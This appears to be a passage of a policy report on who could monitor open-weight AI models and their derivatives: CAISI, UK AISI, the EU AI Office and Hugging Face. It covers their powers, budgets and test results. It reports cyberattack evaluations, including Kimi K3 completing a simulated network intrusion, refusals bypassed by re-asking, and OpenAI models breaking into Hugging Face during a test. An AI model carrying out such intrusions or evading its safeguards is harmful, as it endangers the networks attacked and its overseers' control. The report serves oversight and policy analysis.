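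The restriction seems to have remained in place for the most advanced American models, which companies let CAISI test under voluntary agreements. That would explain why ABC News said the center had stopped publishing its research. This is an inference from what CAISI has and hasn't released, since the instruction doesn't appear to be public.

CAISI has less reason to keep its test results secret when a model is open. A detailed report on an unreleased model could tell attackers what will soon be possible, but anyone, including attackers, can download an open model's weights and test them. Keeping the overall findings secret therefore mostly hurts defenders who can't afford their own tests. CAISI could publish the scores and still hold back working exploits and the exact test questions, since developers can't easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen.

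If the pattern since July holds, the dispute has harmed the monitoring of open models less than one would expect from the headlines. But the executive order could change that. Budd's summary includes no exemption from the classified process for open models. If an open model became capable enough to count as a covered frontier model, the government's most detailed assessment of it could be secret even though anyone could download the model. Hospitals and software companies would then lose access to the findings when they most needed them.

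The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI is expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Outsiders can't judge how independent that role will be until they can read the framework.

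### Testing without permission

CAISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly, and the developer can refuse. With an open model, CAISI can download the weights and run them on its own computers, so its lack of legal authority hardly matters for this testing. Z.ai chose who tested GLM-5.3 before the release, but it could not control who tested the model once the weights were public.

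CAISI can't compel disclosure, which matters more for everything else a monitor might want to know. It can't make a developer hand over training data, internal safety test results or unreleased weights. It also can't require a model hub or cloud company to say who is downloading or running a model. It has to rely on what people publish or volunteer and what other agencies share.

CAISI also can't do much about a bad result. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. If CAISI finds that an open model readily helps with cyberattacks, it can warn the public and brief other agencies, but it can't order the developer to fix the model or a hub to remove it. The Commerce Department has some power over foreign companies. It has placed Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, on its Entity List, which restricts American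 exports to the company. That can make it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

CAISI also seems to have little influence within the government. It was only marginally involved when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on what the technology could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before Anthropic switched the models off. Transformer attributes the decision mainly to a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were closed American models that the government could have taken offline. Officials have fewer options when they are warned about an open model, so they may have even less reason to act.

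### Bills to put CAISI into law

CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce Department, and Congress has been considering whether to give it a firmer legal basis. The main bill, H.R. 9363, is the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would amend a 2020 law on AI research to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST. The committee approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop says the vote was unanimous.

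The bill would allow $20 million a year, which is twice the current appropriation but less than IFP's limited center would need. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte wanted to raise the figure to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment and withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead blame a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators, which was $20 million for CAISI.

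H.R. 9363 would make the center more stable without giving it much power over companies. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the center's work with industry as voluntary. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority or money. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence and attract better staff. It would also make the center harder to abolish. But the White House could still withhold an inconvenient report unless the law also gave CAISI a clear duty to publish.

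The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, is a more ambitious proposal. According to Transformer, it would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license independent organizations to audit AI models. Developers of frontier models would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

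This requirement would give CAISI some authority over American developers. It would do less about open models from abroad, since a Chinese company could ignore it and publish its weights on a Chinese hub. It also wouldn't cover the many people who make modified versions of open models unless Congress defined them as frontier developers, which would put a heavy burden on hobbyists and small companies.

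The draft has little chance in this Congress because most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws. H.R. 9363 has a better chance, but it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January. Its supporters would then have to start again, though they would have some help. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment, and her party will control Congress next year.

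### Chinese models and everyone else's

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American businesses' use of Chinese open models. During a seven-month investigation, they collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and inventory.

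The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. One group of their recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running." The committees compare the spread of these models to that of Huawei telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to help remove. They note that finding every derivative of a model is far harder than finding every piece of equipment.

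CAISI's current job does not include finding out which models are in use. A benchmark can show that GLM-5.3 is good at writing exploits, but not which banks use a product built on it. The committees had to ask companies directly, and they looked closely at only three. They could also use Congress's power to subpoena records. CAISI has no such power, so it would need either companies' cooperation or a law requiring them to disclose which models they use.

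The committees also point to breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Investigators had to establish this from the attacks themselves. CAISI's earlier tests could show that a DeepSeek model might be useful to attackers, but they couldn't detect that someone was using one against Korean banks.

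Concentrating on Chinese models makes some sense, because they include the most capable open models and CAISI has limited money. But the choice also fits the government's commercial aims. Trump's budget request describes CAISI's expansion as a way to promote American AI and its dominance over foreign competitors. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

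This complicates CAISI's otherwise good score on incentive. The center doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a department whose job is to help American business. Finding a serious flaw in a Chinese model would please its political superiors, while finding the same flaw in an American open model that the government wants other countries to adopt might cause them trouble. Nothing suggests that CAISI's staff have altered results for this reason. The bigger danger is that they never get the time or permission to look for such flaws.

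CAISI's reports do include American models, usually as a baseline for measuring Chinese ones. That gives them some scrutiny but doesn't cover every widely used American open model or its derivatives. A modified version of OpenAI's popular gpt-oss-120b could cause harm whether or not a Chinese model was better at hacking. Another gap is the modified image models that offenders use to make child sexual abuse material, which a program focused on national competition and frontier abilities has little reason to test.

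CAISI could correct much of this by choosing models by risk instead of nationality. It could commit to testing every open model above a set capability level or download count, and publishing results on the same schedule for Google and OpenAI as for DeepSeek and Z.ai. With about $10 million a year, it would have to set those thresholds high.

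## The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI does much the same job as CAISI with about eight times the money. DSIT, the British science and technology department, gave the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned for £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year after that until 2029/30. That is close to what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need, though UK AISI also funds research and grants.

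Shortly before the October 2026 Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million. The Treasury doesn't say how many years the money covers. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year. The Treasury expects the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, but doesn't mention derivatives.

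The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). This could help detect some misuse, but not all of it, because an open model that writes fraudulent emails for a criminal is doing what its operator intended.

The AI minister, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute had over a hundred technical staff. They study hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, loss of control and AI's effects on society. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector.

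### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, but it first published an estimate of the gap between open and closed models in July 2026. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the best open model at hacking when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each time. The institute has 96 such tasks but used 70 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. When it ran the full set with a much larger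 token limit, each open model still matched the same closed models.

The second part, called "The Last Ones," was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model started with access to the network and had to work through a chain of 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
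|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier |
| Simulated network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one attack run | $46 | $1.19 |

The institute summarized these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag on that test was longer than seven months.

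The institute considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, partly because it has fewer such scenarios. The institute also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

The difference matters for monitoring because better scaffolding might fix a planning problem without changing the weights. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

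The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. But the institute didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and it thinks the results slightly understate what they can do. Safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

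### Figures that stayed internal

The institute kept its 2025 measurements of the hacking gap internal until the July 2026 study, at least nine months after the release of the last of the open models it had measured. The measurements indicated six to ten months of warning, so most or all of that time had passed before the public could read them.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, said that open models were four to eight months behind. The institute took that estimate from external data, although it had been running its own hacking tests on open models.

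Officials may have seen the internal figures much earlier, since the institute's purpose is to inform government. But unpublished figures don't help a hospital's IT department decide how quickly to replace old software. The institute may have wanted to check its methods before publishing, which is reasonable for a new test. Security would be a weak reason to withhold the figures, as it is for CAISI's results on open models. The institute has promised to keep evaluating leading open models. It would be a better public monitor if it also committed to publishing the gap on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

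### The joint test of Kimi K3

The institute's next published test came much sooner. CAISI (2026) posted the results of its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. This gave defenders a short warning before anyone could download the model. But testing so early meant that the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run.

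Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

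Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, whereas the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. CAISI cautioned that its overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for other models because it was based on this one benchmark.

CAISI updated the assessment on August 12 without marking what had changed. A security team that planned around the July version can't easily tell whether it needs to revise its plans. Adding a dated list of changes would take almost no work.

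### What it would cost to test 1,000 derivatives

At list prices, ten runs of the simulated attack on GLM-5.2 cost about $460. Ten runs on each of 1,000 derivatives of the same size would cost about $460,000. That would pay for about 16 months of one specialist's time, using IFP's American figure of $350,000 a year with overheads, and is less than 1% of UK AISI's annual budget. The same number of runs on derivatives of DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $12,000.

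Doing fewer runs would save money but make it easier to miss a capable derivative. If a derivative completes the attack one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did, a single run would miss this ability 90% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The average number of steps completed varies less, so a monitor could do a few runs on every derivative and then test those with high averages more thoroughly.

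However, $460,000 covers only the tokens. List prices apply to models that a commercial provider already runs for many customers. Nobody sells access to most derivatives, so the monitor would have to rent machines, load each model and pay for the time when the machines sit idle. Large models need expensive machines, and setting up 1,000 models is a substantial engineering job even if software does most of it.

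Someone also has to adapt the test to each model. Derivatives can differ in how they call tools or keep track of their earlier reasoning, and a mismatch with the test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 had such a mismatch, which its staff found by checking the logs of 41 tasks. Such mistakes would be much easier to overlook in 10,000 runs.

Reading the transcripts would take longer still. A specialist who spent an hour on one run per derivative would need 1,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Reading all ten runs for each derivative at that pace would take about six years. AI models could do most of the reading, but people would still have to check a sample and investigate surprising results.

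All of this would cover only one risk. A derivative that is mediocre at attacking networks might still help someone make a biological weapon or produce child sexual abuse material. Those risks need different tests and experts.

The main constraint is skilled people's time. UK AISI could easily afford the tokens, but its hundred or so technical specialists have plenty of other work. Narayan wants the institute to play a significant part in shaping technical standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to support British companies that test AI and to develop ways of verifying and tracing what AI agents do, although they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Screening derivatives would compete with all of this for the specialists' time.

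That time is probably best spent choosing which derivatives to test. If a team could identify the few that someone had trained further on attacks, it would learn more from 20 careful tests than from 1,000 automatic ones.

### Access to closed models

Like CAISI, UK AISI can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. Some developers had not given it this access by 2024, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

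In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration later reversed its position (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the institute regained access after 17 days.

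This affects the monitoring of open models because the institute measures them against the best closed ones. For the Kimi K3 test, the evaluators used US models with their outer safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally can't do. If the institute could test only the public versions, refusals would make the closed models look less capable, and the open models' gap to them would look smaller than it is. The institute would have had no version of Mythos 5.1 to test, because Anthropic initially gave that model only to selected US organizations.

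The arrangement also gives the institute mixed incentives. It sells no models, and Britain has few leading developers, so it has less reason than CAISI to favor domestic companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this makes it well suited to be an "honest broker" between the US and China. But it risks losing access if it embarrasses Anthropic or OpenAI, whereas Z.ai can't withdraw access to GLM-5.2 over a harsh report. The institute can therefore be frank about open models and may treat closed ones more gently, which would make the open ones look worse by comparison.

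### Ministers and the missing law

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so ministers ultimately control what it publishes. There is no public evidence that they have blocked a result on an open model or that they were the reason the 2025 figures stayed internal, but nothing in the institute's position would stop them from doing either.

The institute is also close to policymakers. Its job advertisement for a technical programme manager mentions "direct lines to No. 10," the prime minister's office. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These links help worrying results reach the prime minister quickly, but they also make it harder for the institute to publish results that the government would rather keep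 quiet.

Like CAISI, the institute can't compel disclosure, order a correction or have a derivative taken down. Parliament would have to pass a law to change this, and the government has not introduced a bill. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary," but also said that no country could deal with openly distributed models alone and that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

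*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November 18 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. These include no legal powers to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases such as open weights. The government normally responds to such reports within two months, so a response is due around mid-January.

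Of these changes, mandatory incident reporting would probably help most with open models that are already public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading developers are in the US and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But Parliament could require British banks, hospitals and cloud companies to report attacks or failures involving AI. That would give the institute some evidence of how people use open models.

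## The EU AI Office and its legal powers

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, order the developer to change or withdraw a model, and impose fines. But these powers apply to few of the people who modify open models, and no order can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

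### From a first question to a fine

Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out the Office's powers over models, and Article 101 covers fines. Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing these rules, so a developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

Under Article 89, the Office can take the steps it needs to monitor whether developers follow the rules. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about the model's developer. The Office has also opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

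A scientific panel of experts can also warn the Office. The Commission selects the experts under Article 68, and they must be independent of AI developers. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert", which must include reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The panel can't order anything itself, and the Office can decide not to act.

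Article 91 lets the Office demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, but it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. For the evaluation, the Office can hire outside experts, including members of the panel, and require access to the model and its source code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this access as the most significant part of the evaluation power.

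The Office can download an open model's weights, as CAISI does, but testing them informally doesn't have the legal effect of a formal evaluation. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Office can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." Results from CAISI or Epoch might persuade the Office to start an evaluation, but they can't replace one.

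Article 93 lets the Office require a developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those offenses.

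### What began in August 2026

Enforcement started on schedule on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers. Their duties had already applied since August 2, 2025, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Models already on the EU market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This gives DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, an extra year, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was released three days after the cutoff.

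The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It left Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 unchanged.

The amendments gave the Office stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build from models. If the same company made both the model and the system, as with most chatbots, the Office can now enter its premises, copy its records and recover the cost of enforcement when it finds a violation. These powers don't cover models, so the Office couldn't use them to search a company's offices over weights that the company publishes for others to run.

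### The open-source exemption

The Act requires less of developers who release models under a free and open-source license. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the Office or an information pack for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

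Some open-weight models don't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The license must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use.

The exemption makes monitoring harder. The Office can still ask an exempt developer for information under Article 91, but the developer may never have documented it.

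None of this applies to a model with systemic risk, which the Act defines mainly by its capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the required capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users.

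The developer of a systemic-risk model has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act's preamble says that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open-source release.

But the computing threshold can miss capable models. A standard estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reports 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, released in December 2024. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The developer of such a model doesn't have to notify the Commission on the basis of computing power, so someone else has to notice what the model can do. The scientific panel could probably help most with open models by doing this.

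The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warned that the Act could subject closed models to rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones to very little. The lapse of the exemption is supposed to prevent this, but it will work only if the Office identifies the right models, including those that reach high capability with less computing power.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

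The Act places its duties on a model's "provider," normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens approximately when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The 10^23 figure comes from the guidelines' definition of a general-purpose model, which EUbusiness describes as one that can generate language, images or video and was trained with more than 10^23 operations.

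The table shows three hypothetical cases. Each model uses 60 billion parameters per token, and both derivatives are based on the original release in the first row.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large original release | 40 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 | 10^25 for systemic risk | Developer has systemic-risk duties and no open-source exemption |
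| Light fine-tune | 100 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^24, a third of the original | Modifier does not become a provider |
| Heavily retrained derivative | 15 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24, a third of the original | Modifier becomes a provider, with systemic-risk duties |

The developer of the original release must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If that argument fails, the Office can demand the developer's safety tests, evaluate the model and order changes.

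The light fine-tune used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that would make its maker a provider, but that can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The Office can't demand documents from the maker under Article 91 or order changes under Article 93, because both articles apply to providers. People who only merge or compress models will almost never reach that threshold either, because they do little or no further training.

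A company that heavily retrains an existing model has to answer to the Office. It can limit its technical documentation to what it changed, including any new training data, but it also has to assess and reduce the new model's systemic risks. Few companies will attempt retraining on this scale because it is so expensive. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that, for now, few modifications would be extensive enough to trigger these duties.

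The test is a reasonable way to spare hobbyists and small companies paperwork, but a poor way to find dangerous derivatives. Removing a safeguard can take little compute, while a change that takes much more may only teach the model a language such as Finnish.

The AI Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity," even for free, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hobbyist who uploads a derivative without any business purpose may therefore fall outside the rules, however large the modification.

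A new ban covers part of this gap. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for this purpose and to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, even if they are released under an open-source license.

The ban is relevant to the modified open image models that offenders use, but someone who uploads only weights might argue that the weights are a model and not yet a system. National authorities will have to enforce much of the ban, since the AI Office supervises a system mainly when the same company made both the system and its model. 高 reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

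### Developers and copies out of reach

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It therefore covers Z.ai, which is based in China, if Z.ai supplies its models to European users as part of its business.

Making a foreign developer comply is harder. A foreign developer whose model has systemic risk has to appoint a representative in the EU, which at least gives the Office someone to contact. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the Office, but may struggle to collect if the company has no European assets. The Office has more influence over a developer that sells access to its models in Europe, and so could lose customers, than over one that only gives away weights and has little to lose by ignoring a fine.

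A developer might also use its license to keep a model out of the EU. If a European company then builds the model into a product, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The Office can then question that company, although the company may know very little about how the original developer trained the model.

The Office has no practical way to reach a copy on a private machine. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to withdraw the model, meaning stop distributing it. But the article applies only to providers, so the order doesn't bind a hub or other users who have uploaded copies. Hubs have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

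The Office can also order a recall. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming" to return the product or disable its use. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could comply by posting a notice asking people to delete their copies. People who downloaded a model to commit crimes would keep it, and the Office couldn't search thousands of private computers to check. The Act also exempts people from the duties it places on users if they use AI systems for a purely personal, nonprofessional activity.

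These limits make the period before release especially valuable. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which gives the Office time to ask about safeguards before anyone can download the weights. It is less clear whether the Office could insist on testing the model at that stage, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could therefore challenge a formal evaluation in court.

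### Staff, budget and record

The Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Even the higher figure is less than half the number of technical staff at UK AISI, which has over a hundred, and the EU staff also have to handle closed models.

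The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract to evaluate AI agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the Office.

The Commission doesn't seem to publish a separate budget for the Office's work on models. At the $350,000 a year per specialist that IFP assumes for CAISI, 40 specialists would cost roughly $14 million a year. Under the 2026 amendments, the Office is to get "adequate resources", but the normal budget process will determine the amount. The amendments also gave the Office more AI systems to supervise, which will leave its staff less time for models.

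The Office made its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent them to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Office asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

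The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* says the news site Euractiv asked five developers, including Meta and Mistral, whether they had received a request, but none had replied by publication. There were more than 30 recipients, so they probably include some developers of open models. The Office has not publicly announced an evaluation, order or fine aimed at an open-weight model.

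Four months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph compares the Office's work with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, in which the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. A similar pace would be a bigger problem for open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so the Office could still be collecting documents on one model after users had moved on to the next.

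The Commission calls the AI Office's technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't enough. The discussions can produce candid answers from developers that want to cooperate, but they are of little use when a developer doesn't reply.

### Strong powers and few testers

The best argument for paying the AI Office to monitor open models is that it can get information that outsiders can't. For example, few developers of open models publish tests of hostile fine-tuning. If a model has systemic risk, the Office can ask its developer whether it ran such a test, what it found and why it released the weights. The Office can also require a better safeguard in the next version.

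The Office also has reasonably good incentives, because it sells no models and has a legal duty to enforce the Act. But the Commission wants European AI companies to succeed, so a harsh finding about Mistral, Europe's leading developer of open models, would be less welcome than one about a Chinese company.

The Office is weaker on independence because the Act treats it as part of the Commission, whose political leaders ultimately control its enforcement. The scientific panel provides some outside pressure, but it can't force the Office to act. The amendments require the Office to publish its enforcement decisions about AI systems but not its evaluations of models, so security teams might never see a result that could help them.

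The main objection, raised by Christoph, is that enforcement might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but gives the Office little useful safety information. A developer can describe its safeguards accurately and still miss an obvious way around them. The Office therefore needs staff who know enough to doubt the description and have the time and equipment to test the model.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the current safety unit has. Criticism of the Office's resources and pace continued into October 2026, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

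The AI Office can do little with its legal powers if it learns about incidents late. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, according to 高. Developers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents, but the developer of an open model may not know about an attack someone else carried out with a downloaded copy.

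More staff would make the Office a strong monitor of large original releases. It could test the downloaded weights quickly, then use its legal powers to find out what the developer knew. The extra staff would help less with derivatives, because the Office would still have no authority over most of the people who make them. If money is limited, the Commission would probably get more from hiring testers for major releases than from sending more questionnaires.

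## Hugging Face and other model hubs

A model hub can remove a modified model from its site the same day, whereas the AI Office can't order a hobbyist to withdraw one. Hubs also tend to learn of new modified models before regulators do, because makers have to upload them somewhere before others can download them. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face is an obvious company to pay for tracking modified models, though it would be judging models that bring it users and revenue.

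### What a hub can see

When someone uploads a model, the hub records the account, the time and the files. The uploader can add a model card, a page describing what the model is for, and can name the parent model it came from. The hub also counts downloads and receives complaints. Outsiders can look up much of this for public models, but only the hub can see private uploads, connection records and the files it has removed.

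This information has commercial value. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra expects it to show Nvidia which models are gaining ground weeks before the technology press notices. A safety monitor could use the same data to decide what to test, since a sudden rise in downloads of an obscure derivative is a good reason to examine it.

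Parent labels, which name the model an upload was based on, help as long as uploaders are honest. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected image models that their makers advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, and 92% of these named their parent model. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the label blank or enter a false one, and there is still no reliable way to check millions of labels against the weights.

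Download counts are hard to interpret. Ten thousand downloads could come from ten thousand people, or from one company's servers fetching the same file every time they restart. The hub can't track what anyone does with the model after downloading it.

Hugging Face also can't see models that people get elsewhere. Many people run models with Ollama, a program that has its own online library. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models stripped of their safeguards. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

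### Scanning files is not testing models

Hugging Face checks every file for malicious code each time an uploader changes a repository, the folder that holds a model's files, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, and Picklescan, which it built with Microsoft, according to the software company JFrog. JFrog and the security company Protect AI also supply scanners to the hub. Protect AI reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned 4 million models.

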